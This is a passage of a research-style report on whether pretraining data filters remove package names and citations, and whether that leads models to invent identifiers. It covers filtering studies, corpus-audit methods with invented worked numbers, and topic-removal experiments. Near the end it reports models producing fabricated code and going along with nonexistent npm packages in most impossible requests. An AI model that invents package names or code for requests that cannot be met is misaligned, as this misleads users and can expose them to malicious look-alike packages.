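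If package listings make up one in 10,000 good examples and one in 1,000 web pages, they would score 0.09. If friendly explanations make up one in 10 good examples and one in 100 web pages, they would score 0.91. A changelog entry such as "Fixed a crash on startup, updated three dependencies" has little in common with a Reddit explanation, and a page of references has even less.

The effect on bare lists may be small, because the earlier rules remove most of them before the classifier runs. Those rules had also cleaned the web sample used in training, so it contained few lists, and the classifier may score the remaining ones erratically. The classifier probably has more effect on documentation, release notes and forum threads, which contain enough sentences to pass the rules. Some of these pages may benefit. OpenHermes reportedly includes programming help, so a tutorial that explains an install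 command in plain language could score well.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) used an older Google classifier whose examples of good text were Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The classifier gave low scores to code, academic papers and biomedical papers. In C4, high-scoring pages were longer and contained more personal names, but fewer email addresses, postal addresses and phone numbers. Contact details, like package names, are exact strings that often appear outside full sentences, so this is a hint that a classifier can favour names in prose while removing other exact strings.

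Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted how many mentions of named people filters removed from samples of Common Crawl. They built two quality classifiers, each trained on 50,000 good documents and 50,000 ordinary web pages. The classifier whose good documents came from Wikipedia removed 11% to 17% of the mentions, depending on the gender and origin of the people named. The one whose good documents were web pages linked from Reddit removed 33% to 45%.

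The two classifiers removed 15% and 45% of the sentences that mentioned these people, so the choice of good examples made a threefold difference. Both filters were much milder than the one in DataComp-LM. The study also counted only people with Wikipedia pages, whose names appear in ordinary prose far more often than package names do.

### Side effects on trained models

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters to measure how choices about training data affect performance. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models are so small, but few others have compared so many choices. To test the quality filter, they trained models on C4 filtered at different cutoffs, fine-tuned them to answer questions, and compared them with a model trained on all of C4. The table gives the percentage change in score.

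| Subject of the questions | 91% of the text kept | 46% of the text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | +6.4 | +0.8 |
| Biomedical | +6.1 | +1.7 |
| Common sense | +4.7 | +2.0 |
| Wikipedia | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Books | −2.2 | −6.7 |
| Average of all subjects | +2.5 | +0.7 |

The filter helped most with questions on academic and biomedical subjects, although text of those kinds had scored low, and it made answers about books worse, although books had scored high. A low average score for one kind of page therefore does not by itself predict that models will get worse at the subject. However, many of these questions come with a passage to read, so a model can improve on them without remembering more facts.

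The same team also removed whole sources from the Pile, a corpus with 22 labelled parts. Removing biomedical papers lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, which supports the second link. But academic scores rose by 2.2% when the team removed academic papers, and fell by 5.9% when it removed Common Crawl. Longpre and colleagues suggest that ordinary web pages cover most academic topics. This coverage protects a model's general knowledge of a subject better than its knowledge of references, whose details rarely appear outside bibliographies.

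Nait Saada and colleagues found a side effect of quality filtering that benchmark scores can mask. They trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly selective portions of a web corpus, using several different collections as the filter's examples of good text. Stricter filters generally raised accuracy on school science questions, but with most of the collections, they eventually made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves. For two collections, the strictest filters gave worse predictions than no filter.

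To find out why, they divided one collection into ten parts according to the classifier's scores. As the filter became stricter, the models improved steadily on the top tenth but became much worse on the bottom tenth, which most resembled ordinary web text. A developer could therefore include documentation pages among the good examples and still lose similar pages from the web, if the classifier scores those pages as too ordinary. The study measured prediction of whole documents, so it does not show whether prediction got worse for names or numbers than for other words.

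Developers also use popularity as a stand-in for quality, mostly for code. *SantaCoder* (2023) tested four ways of preparing source code for a small model, including one that kept only files from GitHub projects with at least five stars, which users give to projects they like. The star filter was the only new filter that clearly did harm, significantly lowering scores on writing code from a description. This was unexpected because earlier developers had used stars to select good code. Most public projects have few stars, so the filter may have removed too much variety. It would also tend to remove code that uses obscure packages, although the tests did not measure invented package names.

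### More computation, and the problem of false names

In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, the larger models eventually did better on unfiltered text than on text from even the full DataComp-LM pipeline. That pipeline had kept only about 14 million of the sample's 670 million tokens, so they repeated the comparison with 100 million filtered tokens, and the models still did better on the unfiltered sample.

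The advantage of unfiltered text takes longer to appear as the pool grows. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through 670 million unfiltered tokens to overtake a model trained on text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules. It needed about three passes for 2 billion tokens and ten for 10 billion. For all of Common Crawl, this is projected to take 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the study's estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. Filtering therefore remains useful at current levels of compute, and the result is more relevant to how strict future filters should be.

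Without filtering, false statements also stay in the training data. To see how common these are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for keywords from exam questions and asked a language model whether each matching document supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 supporting documents and 0.14 contradicting ones. The difference was similar or larger in the other three subjects. They warn that models trained on unfiltered text could still learn some errors in rare cases.

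Package names could be one of those cases, because misleading names such as `rest_framework` are common in correct code. The paper includes a simple model of when filtering helps. Let p be the share of relevant statements that are right, a the share of right statements that the filter keeps, and b the share of wrong statements that it keeps. After filtering, the share that is right becomes

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

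Filtering improves this share only if a is larger than b. Suppose a corpus contains 60 passages that correctly give `djangorestframework` as the package to install and 40 that suggest `rest_framework`. If most of the correct names are in terse install instructions and the misleading ones are in chatty blog posts, a filter might keep 5% of the correct passages and 10% of the misleading ones. That would leave three correct passages and four misleading ones, so the correct share would fall from 60% to 43%. If the misleading passages were mostly on spam pages, the same filter would raise it.

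### ElephantBench and facts from rejected pages

A direct way to look for damage is to ask models about facts on the pages that a quality filter rejects. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ElephantBench from such pages. They ran the DataComp-LM classifier on a public web corpus, kept the low-scoring part, and used a language model to find pairs of pages that gave conflicting versions of the same fact. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August.

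A language model wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 of these disagreements, and 1,094 remained after checking. The 32 models tested had to answer from memory. An answer counted as complete if it gave every documented version of the fact, partial if it gave only some of them, and failed if it gave none or included an incorrect one. The table shows the percentage of questions in each category for some of the models.

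| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4 | 45.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4 | 47.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 15.0 | 60.7 | 24.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.9 | 42.5 | 51.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.2 | 38.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7 | 17.0 | 81.4 |

The strongest models failed on 2% to 3% of the questions, but five of the six models with fewer than 10 billion parameters failed on more than half.

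We can't safely conclude from the low failure rates that quality filters do little harm to large models, because of how Pan and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a question only if a search program found support for each answer outside the original pages, in authoritative sources such as Wikipedia. Human reviewers then checked the evidence. This was a sensible way to keep mistakes and rumours out of the benchmark, but it also means that every answer exists in at least one good source that a filter would probably keep. The benchmark therefore excludes the facts that a filter can remove completely, which are those that appear only on rejected pages. An example would be a little-used package that appears only in a changelog and two forum threads.

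ElephantBench also doesn't include matched models trained with and without the filter, so its scores cannot show what the filter changed. Model size seems to matter a great deal. In the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81.4% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 8.5% for the 397-billion-parameter model, even though the developers presumably trained both on similar text.

The failure rate also doesn't measure how often models invented answers. The models were instructed to say so if they did not know, and Pan and colleagues counted those replies as failures along with wrong answers. A small model that failed on half of the questions might have invented an answer to every one of those questions or declined to answer them all. The benchmark would be a useful test of the third link if it counted the two kinds of failure separately.

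The study does provide some evidence about frequency. Pan and colleagues counted the documents in the web corpus that supported each version of a fact, excluding the pages they had used to write the question. With the count for the rarer version held fixed, a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the count for the more common version was associated with a failure rate 10 percentage points lower. The same increase for the rarer version, with the other count held fixed, was associated with a complete recall rate 15 points higher. These are only correlations, and the models' training data may differ from this corpus.

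A model could likewise recall a library's import name but not its rarer package name. Models also did poorly on small factual details about products. On average, they fully answered 6.2% of the questions about consumer products and services, compared with 38.7% of those about people, organisations and events.

### Removing a topic on purpose

Developers sometimes remove a subject from the training data to make a model less useful for causing harm. To study the effect, researchers train similar models with and without the removed text, which is close to the comparison required to test the filtering hypothesis. These experiments test dangerous knowledge instead of package names, but they can still show whether a classifier's deletions reduce what a model knows.

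In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a small language model to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed documents that scored above a cutoff, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered text. Both datasets had the same number of examples.

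Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the removed subject fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the filter reduced accuracy from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8, the 33% relative fall that Chen and colleagues report. Scores for general knowledge, code, prose and mathematics did not drop significantly at this cutoff.

The team also found that a classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to its effect on a model. One classifier was the most accurate on test documents written by a language model. When the researchers added it as a second stage, the filtered model did slightly better on the questions about weapons, the opposite of what they wanted. They suggest that the test documents differed too much from real web pages. A quality classifier could likewise do well on a hand-picked sample but remove useful pages from the real corpus.

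In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They listed 6,178 technical terms linked to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A two-stage version sent those documents to a classifier and removed only the ones it flagged. They trained all the models on 550 billion tokens.

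| Training text | Removed topic, options shown | Removed topic, options scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

In the first test, the model chose from four possible answers. In the second, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the others, which makes it harder to guess by comparing the options. The filtered models fell to about chance on this second test. They still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they had lost the knowledge but could still read about the subject.

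These results and the experiment by Kandpal and colleagues are strong evidence for the second link. Removing text about a subject makes a model less accurate on it, even when the total amount of training stays the same and general scores barely change.

Neither study tested the third link, because neither measured whether the filtered models guessed or abstained. The multiple-choice format gave the models no way to decline, and O'Brien and colleagues had not trained theirs to follow instructions. But O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so another team could give the filtered and unfiltered versions the beginnings of real references and compare the completions. If the filtered model invented more details than the unfiltered one for biomedical papers but not for papers in other fields, that would connect all three links for citations.

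The result might still differ for a quality classifier. A topic filter removes most discussion of a subject along with its details, whereas a quality classifier is more likely to keep a readable article about a software library and discard the changelog that gives its exact package name. Losing only the exact name may lead a model to invent one more often than losing the whole subject would.

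## Auditing the corpus: which identifiers survive each step

Without training a model, a developer can measure which cleaning steps remove package names and references. They can count a sample of these identifiers before and after each step, then compare the share removed with the share of ordinary text removed. This tests only whether cleaning removes identifiers, not whether their removal leads a model to invent them. Nobody appears to have published such an audit for package names or references.

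### Choosing the identifiers

The sample should come from outside the corpus, because a list compiled from cleaned text would omit every name that the cleaning had deleted. PyPI and npm list all their packages, and bibliographic databases list publications with their DOIs. A simple random sample would consist almost entirely of obscure entries, so it is better to group packages into bands by downloads and articles by citations, then draw the same number from each band. The middle bands may matter most, since Kandpal and colleagues found that deletion mainly harmed facts that had been common enough to learn.

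Packages whose import names differ from their package names, such as `opencv-python` and `djangorestframework`, are best grouped separately. Names that are also ordinary words, such as `requests`, are safe to count only inside commands. The search also has to cover spelling variants that the installer accepts, such as `scikit_learn` for `scikit-learn`. For references, the DOI is the easiest string to count. If an entry has no DOI, the developer can search for the title near the first author's surname.

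### Survival and relative survival

The survival rate is the share of an identifier's occurrences that remain after a step. A low rate is hard to interpret alone, because a step that discards 90% of all text will discard many package names without singling them out. Dividing by the survival rate of ordinary text corrects for this:

relative survival = (occurrences after / occurrences before) ÷ (tokens after / tokens before)

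A relative survival of 1 means the step removed the identifier at the same rate as everything else, and a value well below 1 indicates that the step removed it disproportionately. Relative survival is also the factor by which the identifier's occurrences per billion tokens change. If a developer always trains on the same number of tokens, a value of 0.25 means the name appears a quarter as often during training.

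The plain counts still matter, because a model cannot learn a name that has no copies left. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) searched the training data of the open Apertus models for harmful terms. They reported plain counts because earlier research suggested that memorisation depends on how many times a model sees something, not on what share of the text it makes up.

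S2ORC is a collection of scientific papers, and peS2o is a cleaned version of it. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) counted 59.9 billion tokens in S2ORC and 44.0 billion in peS2o, so about 73.5% of the text survived. The string "[1][2][3][", which comes from runs of citation numbers, occurred about 645,000 times in S2ORC and 457,000 times in peS2o, a survival rate of 70.9%. Dividing this rate by the rate for all text gives a relative survival of 0.96, so the cleaning removed these markers at almost the same rate as other text. The counts are approximate, and a citation number is not a full reference, but the same calculation works for DOIs.

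Totals can hide losses among the names most at risk, because a few famous packages account for most of the occurrences. For each popularity band, the audit should report the median survival rate, the share of names with no occurrences left and the share with exactly one. Rates for single names are too noisy to use. If 10 of a package's 100 install commands survive, the 95% confidence interval for its survival rate runs from about 6% to 17%. The true uncertainty is larger, because pages from one website tend to be kept or removed together.

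### Counting contexts separately

The same package name can appear in several kinds of text, and a model learns something different from each:

| Context | Example | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Install command | `pip install opencv-python` | What to install |
| Dependency file | `opencv-python==4.10.0.84` | That the package exists and projects use it |
| Import line | `import cv2` | What the code loads |
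| Prose mention | "the opencv-python package" | What the name refers to |
| Full reference entry | Authors, title, journal, year and DOI together | Which details belong to the same work |

The total number of package names in a corpus can be a misleading measure of what filtering removes. In The Stack, a large collection of source code, Elazar and colleagues found the address of the npm registry after the word "resolved" about 1.42 billion times. Lock files record packages in this form, so they probably account for most occurrences of JavaScript package names in that corpus. The total would therefore fall sharply if a filter removed lock files, but would hardly change if it removed every install command.

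Reference counts need a similar check. The most common duplicate document in RedPajama is a short template that cites the International Plant Names Index and gives the place of publication as "null". It occurs 213,922 times, according to *What's In My Big Data?* A program that counted every citation-like page would include all of these copies, so someone should read a sample of the matches.

If only a package's import lines survive cleaning, a model may learn the wrong install name. Import and install names usually match, so a model that has seen only `import cv2` is likely to write `pip install cv2`. For packages whose two names differ, the audit should therefore track the number of import lines per install command.

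### A worked example with made-up numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer extracts a trillion tokens from the web and counts 100,000 install commands, 200,000 import lines, 300,000 prose mentions and 50,000 full references from the chosen sample. The text then goes through three cleaning steps.

| | Hand-written rules | Deduplication | Quality classifier | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
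| All text kept | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| Install commands kept | 10% | 50% | 9% | 0.45% |
| **Relative survival** | | | | |
| Install commands | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| Import lines | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| Prose mentions | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Full references | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

For install commands, the hand-written rules are the step to fix. They keep 40% of the text but only 10% of the install commands, a relative survival of 0.25. The classifier keeps the smallest fraction of install commands, 9% of those that reach it, but it also keeps only 10% of all text, so its relative survival is 0.9. For references, the problem is the classifier, which halves their share of the text.

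The relative survival rates for each step multiply to give the final figure, so the developer can see how much each step contributes. The cleaned corpus has 450 install commands and 2,700 import lines, or six import lines for every install command, up from two at the start. Prose mentions have become more concentrated while install commands have become scarcer. This combination may lead a model to guess the package name, because it has learned about the library but not what to install.

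The developer can find the rule responsible by running each rule separately on the text that entered the step. An ordinary log would be less reliable because it records only the first rule that rejected a page, even if three others would also have rejected it. If a punctuation rule removes most of the install commands, the developer could exempt lines that begin with `pip install` or `npm install` and count again.

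Some steps need extra care:

- **Extraction.** The text before this step is HTML, and syntax highlighting can put tags in the middle of a command. A plain search would miss those commands, so the developer should first strip the tags without discarding any visible text.
- **Masking.** This step changes strings instead of removing pages, so the developer should read what the pattern matches. Elazar and colleagues searched for IP addresses and checked 100 random matches in each corpus by hand. Only 30% were real IP addresses in RedPajama and 55% in The Stack. For email addresses in The Stack, the figure was 53%. Some of the false matches may have been version numbers.
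- **Deduplication.** Lost occurrences may all be copies of one page. Counting the websites that mention each name, as well as the occurrences, shows whether independent mentions disappeared too.

The final count should cover the whole training mixture, including source code, scientific papers and any text repeated during training. If GitHub files supply plenty of install commands, losing many from web pages may not matter.

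### A precedent from harm filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran this kind of audit on mentions of people. They tested two quality classifiers and five filters meant to remove harmful text (two word lists and three toxicity classifiers). They took five samples of about 102,820 English pages each from Common Crawl, found the people named on those pages and used Wikidata, a public database, to group them by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin.

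The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Across the five filters and two origins, filtering removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men in nine of ten comparisons, and an equal share in the tenth. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters make women more underrepresented in training data.

The word list removed mentions of Western women at almost twice the rate for Western men, but it still kept 95.8% of the mentions of women and 97.7% of those of men. The losses among Western women were uneven. The occupation that the harm filters removed most often for them was pornographic actor, which was not among their five most common occupations. An audit of package names could likewise find a small average loss that falls almost entirely on one programming language or documentation site.

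The study's quality classifier trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful (the figure in the paper's table; its text gives 93.5%). The relative survival of harmful sentences was therefore about 1.06. For the classifier trained on web pages linked from Reddit, which kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the harmful ones, it was 1.26. Both classifiers left text with a higher concentration of harmful sentences than before, which would surprise a developer who assumed that "quality" filters also remove harmful text.

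Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people. Install commands are much rarer, so a random sample of this size would contain few for any one package. A developer could instead search the uncleaned corpus for pages with the chosen identifiers, then run those pages through the filters alongside a random sample of ordinary pages. This works for steps that process each page separately, but not for deduplication, where the result for one page depends on the rest of the corpus.

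### Tools for searching a corpus

Scanning trillions of tokens for every name would be slow, so most tools first build an index. The tools differ in how strictly they match a string, which matters more for package names than for ordinary words.

*What's In My Big Data?* (WIMBD) presents two kinds of tools for examining a corpus. One counts chosen features, such as web domains or email addresses, across the whole corpus. The other uses Elasticsearch, a common search engine, to find documents that contain a given phrase. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a similar index of FineWeb that returns a text snippet with each match, which would help in sorting matches by context.

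Elasticsearch can miscount exact identifiers if it is configured for ordinary prose. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used settings that split text into words, convert capitals to lower case and remove accents, so a search for `opencv-python` would probably also match the phrase "OpenCV Python". Elasticsearch can also store exact forms, and an audit should use those.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) counts strings using a suffix array, the sorted list that Lee and colleagues used to find repeated passages. All occurrences of a string are next to each other in the list, so the program finds the first and last and calculates the count from their positions. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. But the index stores tokens, and the tokenizer can split the same name differently after a space than after a quotation mark. In the example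 in infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the first token of the query includes a leading space, so a search for a bare package name may miss some occurrences.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by indexing the raw bytes of the text. Its compressed index is 44% of the size of the corpus. Searches are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for strings of ten bytes or fewer and up to 25 seconds for strings of 1,000 bytes. For package names, exact matching justifies the slower searches.

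*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer instead of a list of names. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the model's training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows up to ten documents for each. It suits identifiers poorly because a passage can contain a full stop only at the end, which would split most DOIs and version numbers. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on code snippets of seven tokens but poorly on those longer than 15 when someone had renamed the variables. OLMoTrace could therefore find a copied import line but miss the tutorial around it.

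| Tool | Reported cost | Open corpora it covers |
|---|---|---|
| WIMBD | About $443 for all its analyses of C4, not counting the search engine | Ten, including C4, the Pile, RedPajama and The Stack |
| infini-gram | Two days on one machine with 128 processors and 10 TB of disk, for 1.4 trillion tokens | C4, the Pile, RedPajama, Dolma, DataComp-LM and OLMo 2's training data |
| infini-gram mini | 50 days on one such machine, or 19 hours on 75, for 46 TB of text | The Pile, DataComp-LM and three Common Crawl snapshots from 2025 |
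| OLMoTrace | A machine with 64 processors and 40 TB of fast disk, for 4.5 seconds per answer | The training data of three OLMo models |

Anyone can query the infini-gram indexes online, but its Python package is licensed only for non-commercial use. A company could instead build on the suffix-array program by Lee and colleagues, which has a more permissive licence.

Two of these corpora differ in more than filtering. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* gives 893,632 occurrences of "University of Washington" in a Common Crawl snapshot from early 2025 and 3,202,538 in the filtered DataComp-LM corpus. Adjusted for size, the phrase is almost twice as common in the filtered text. This does not show that the filters favour it, because DataComp-LM drew on older snapshots and kept only English, while the 2025 index seems to include every language. Xu and colleagues also extracted the snapshots with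 Resiliparse before indexing them, so comparing the corpora could not reveal what extraction had removed.

A valid comparison needs the same pages before and after filtering. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, C4 exists in filtered and unfiltered versions. An outsider might be able to compare them to check how many install commands C4's rules deleted. For other open pipelines, a researcher could rerun the published code on a sample of Common Crawl and save the text after each step.

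### How much counts can predict

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether counts from training data can predict a model's wrong answers. They used two models trained on RedPajama, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and built a suffix array over 1.3 trillion tokens of that corpus. For each question, they counted how often its key phrases and its sequences of one to five tokens occurred in the corpus, and they made similar counts for the model's answers.

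The counts alone were weak predictors. The question counts reached about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and only for questions the model had to answer from memory. The probability the model gave its own answer was a better predictor. The team then trained small decision trees to separate right answers from wrong ones, using that probability either alone or with the counts. Half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the trees' accuracy for the larger model.

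| Questions | Probability only | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (from memory) | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| TriviaQA (from memory) | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| CoQA (about a given passage) | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The large gain on NQ-Open is less impressive than it looks. A single cutoff on the probability scored 64.2%, better than the tree, and results varied by several points between repeat runs. A second way of scoring the counts lowered the tree's accuracy to 55.2%. Zhang and colleagues examined one of the trees and found that the counts had helped it isolate a group of 57 wrong outputs. In the examples they print, the model had written only "Q:" instead of an answer. It is useful to detect these outputs, but they are formatting failures rather than invented facts.

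In NQ-Open, 21.1% of the four-token sequences in the questions also never occurred in the corpus. The missing phrases Zhang and colleagues found, some longer than four tokens, included ordinary wording such as "asked king to send him". A model can often answer a question whose exact wording it has never seen, but it is much less likely to produce a package name it has never seen, unless the name follows an obvious pattern.

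The study therefore gives a reason not to rely on average counts, but it did not directly test the proposed audit. It measured how familiar the wording was, whereas Kandpal and colleagues counted how often a question's subject appeared together with its answer. Counting install commands for a particular library is closer to their method. Even so, both the counts used by Zhang and colleagues and an audit's survival rates are only correlated with errors. An audit can identify steps and names worth investigating, but finding out whether the losses matter requires testing trained models.

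### Ambiguous strings and closed corpora

String counts are too low when information appears in another form. For example, a page may explain that the package for OpenCV is "opencv" followed by a hyphen and "python", or a bibliography may abbreviate the journal and omit the DOI. Counts are too high when a name is ambiguous, as with `container`, an ordinary word that is also one of the invented package names HALOGEN traced. Neither problem affects relative survival much if the share of missed or false matches stays the same after cleaning. But a step that rewrites or reformats pages can change that share, so the developer should read a sample of matches from before and after cleaning.

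Outsiders cannot audit a closed corpus. They can search public substitutes, but those have passed through different filters. The owner has the text and more than enough computing power to audit it. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used for Apertus with less than 0.1% of the computation spent on training the models, a figure that includes trial runs. A company that wants to keep its training data private could publish the share of identifiers that survive each step without releasing any of the text.

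## Auditing the model before release

Counting identifiers before and after a cleaning step shows which ones the step removed, but developers have to test trained models to find out whether the step leads them to invent identifiers. The most informative experiment is to train matched models with and without the step and compare how often they invent identifiers. Testing only the finished model takes less compute and measures how often it invents identifiers, but doesn't show whether the cleaning step is the cause.

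### Matched training runs

The experiment needs two models that differ only in whether they train on the text that entered the cleaning step or the text that the step kept. Both train on the same number of tokens, so the step has to leave enough text to reach that number without extra repetition, because repetition alone can change how well a model learns a name.

The developer then tests both models on two groups of identifiers. The first group contains names that the step removed heavily, for example those with a relative survival below 0.25. The second contains names with a relative survival close to 1, which appeared about equally often in both models' training. A name that kept all its mentions would be a poor choice for the second group because, if the step discarded half of all text, that name would appear twice as often in the filtered model's training as in the other model's.

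The effect of the removal is a difference-in-differences:

effect = (H_filtered − H_unfiltered) − (S_filtered − S_unfiltered)

H is the share of prompts about names the filter removed heavily that a model answers with an invented name, and S is the same share for names the filter spared. A filtered model might give invented names more often on all prompts, and subtracting the second bracket removes that general change. The table gives an example with made-up numbers.

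| Answer | Removed names, unfiltered | Removed names, filtered | Spared names, unfiltered | Spared names, filtered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 45% | 62% | 61% | −14 points |
| Invented | 20% | 29% | 18% | 20% | +7 points |
| Abstained | 20% | 26% | 20% | 19% | +7 points |

Here the removal lowered the model's accuracy by 14 points, which is the second link. The third link is that the model invented answers to half of the questions it no longer got right and abstained on the other half.

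The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the step had not removed any names. That is doubtful if most of the removed names are JavaScript packages and most of the kept names are Python packages. The groups should therefore match in language, original frequency, and whether the package name is the same as the import name.

Pretrained models rarely abstain, so both models also need the same short fine-tuning, including some "I don't know" answers. Fine-tuning on facts that the filter removed could itself make the filtered model guess more. To isolate this effect, the developer could repeat the test with fine-tuning examples matched to what each model knows.

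O'Brien and colleagues ran an experiment with this structure, but they measured multiple-choice accuracy instead of invented identifiers. Filtering with their term list lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on the removed topic and by 0.6 points on general tests, so the effect, taken as the difference between the two changes, was −7.0 points.

One pair of runs is not enough, because scores vary with the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same training with different seeds and found a standard deviation between runs as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora, even at a billion parameters. Testing with more prompts does not reduce this variation. If three pairs of runs gave effects of 5, 7 and 9 points, the average would be 7, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 12. Five pairs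 with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to between 4.5 and 9.5.

A first version of the experiment may not require any new training. Magnusson and colleagues released 1,050 models, trained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes with three seeds each. One corpus is a large web collection, and two others are the top 10% and top 20% of it, as ranked by a DataComp-LM classifier. Another two are Dolma with and without its source code. Researchers have so far tested these models mainly on multiple-choice questions, but anyone could prompt them to complete install commands and references. The largest has a billion parameters, so the results would be informative mainly for common packages.

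### Whether small models predict large ones

Developers usually test a filter on small models and assume that the result will hold for larger ones. On general benchmarks, it often does. Magnusson and colleagues found that in about 80% of comparisons between two corpora, the one that was better for models with 150 million parameters was also better for models with a billion.

Memorised facts may carry over less well. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 synthetic biographies into web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of the text, and began to improve only above 30%. Longer training hardly helped, and at a share of 20% the model still recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. The researchers attribute this to the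 small model's limited capacity, since it reduces its overall error more by learning general language than by storing rare facts. Larger models start to store the facts at lower shares.

A matched experiment with small models could therefore find no effect because neither model had learned the names. A null result is informative only if the unfiltered model gets a fair share of the removed names right, and the experiment should cover at least two model sizes. Magnusson and colleagues often got better predictions from small models by recording the probability of the right answer instead of whether the model chose it. A developer could do the same by recording the probability of `opencv-python` after `pip install`. This measures accuracy but not how often the model invents names, and it may not solve the capacity problem, since Gu and colleagues saw the same sudden jumps in a continuous measure.

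Training settings can also reverse a result. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a 125-million-parameter model to compare the DataComp-LM corpus with a more strictly deduplicated version. The original corpus gave better results at one learning rate (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model) and worse results at a slightly higher one. They recommend a very low learning rate for small test runs. At such a rate, the small-run ranking of 23 corpora closely matched the ranking for fully tuned models with a billion parameters.

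The advice to train at a very low learning rate may not suit this experiment. Wang and colleagues ranked the corpora by how well models predicted general text, and a model trained at such a low rate may memorise few package names. Tuning the learning rate separately for each corpus takes more compute but is safer.

The direction of a filter's effect can depend on size, as it did for most of the filters that Mohri and colleagues tested. Nobody knows at what size, if any, the effect on identifiers would reverse.

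### Testing a finished model

Few developers can afford several large training runs for every filter, but anyone can test a finished model by sending it prompts. The main part of the test is closed-book, meaning the model has no web search or registry access. It should use identifiers from the same popularity bands as the corpus audit, so that the developer can compare each band's error rate with its survival rate.

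For packages, some prompts should ask how to install a described library, and others should set a coding task. Both are necessary because Spracklen and colleagues found that models write names in code that they would often reject if asked. For references, a prompt can give a title, ask for the authors, journal, year and DOI, and let the model leave fields blank.

The test should report correct answers, invented names, abstentions and real names that are wrong for the task separately, because a single rate can be misleading. In Churilov's results, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invention of the five models per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per response (2.15%), largely because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

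A second run should use the same prompts but allow the model to search the web and query registries. The difference between the runs shows how much the model's accuracy depends on tools that some users will not have. The developer should also record whether the model looked up each name before writing it, because a model that checks only low-confidence names will still output invented names that it generates with high confidence.

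A system card, the document describing a new model and its test results, would be a natural place to publish these scores. They are most useful when reported separately for each popularity band, since an average over mostly famous packages and papers could hide a high error rate on less popular ones.

### Requests for packages that do not exist

Users also bring false names from colleagues, old tutorials or other chatbots. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested whether models notice. They wrote 270 programming requests that had no solution, some naming a package that had never existed and others asking for something mathematically impossible, and 91 similar requests that could be solved. Seventeen open models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters answered every request once.

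The models responded to 54% of the impossible requests with fabricated code and refused 31%. They gave valid answers to the other 15%, for example by correcting a misspelt name. Only one of their 1,547 responses to the solvable requests was a wrongful refusal.

False package names were among the hardest cases. The table gives the share of requests for which the models went along with the invention.

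| Invented item | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm packages | 94% | 87% |
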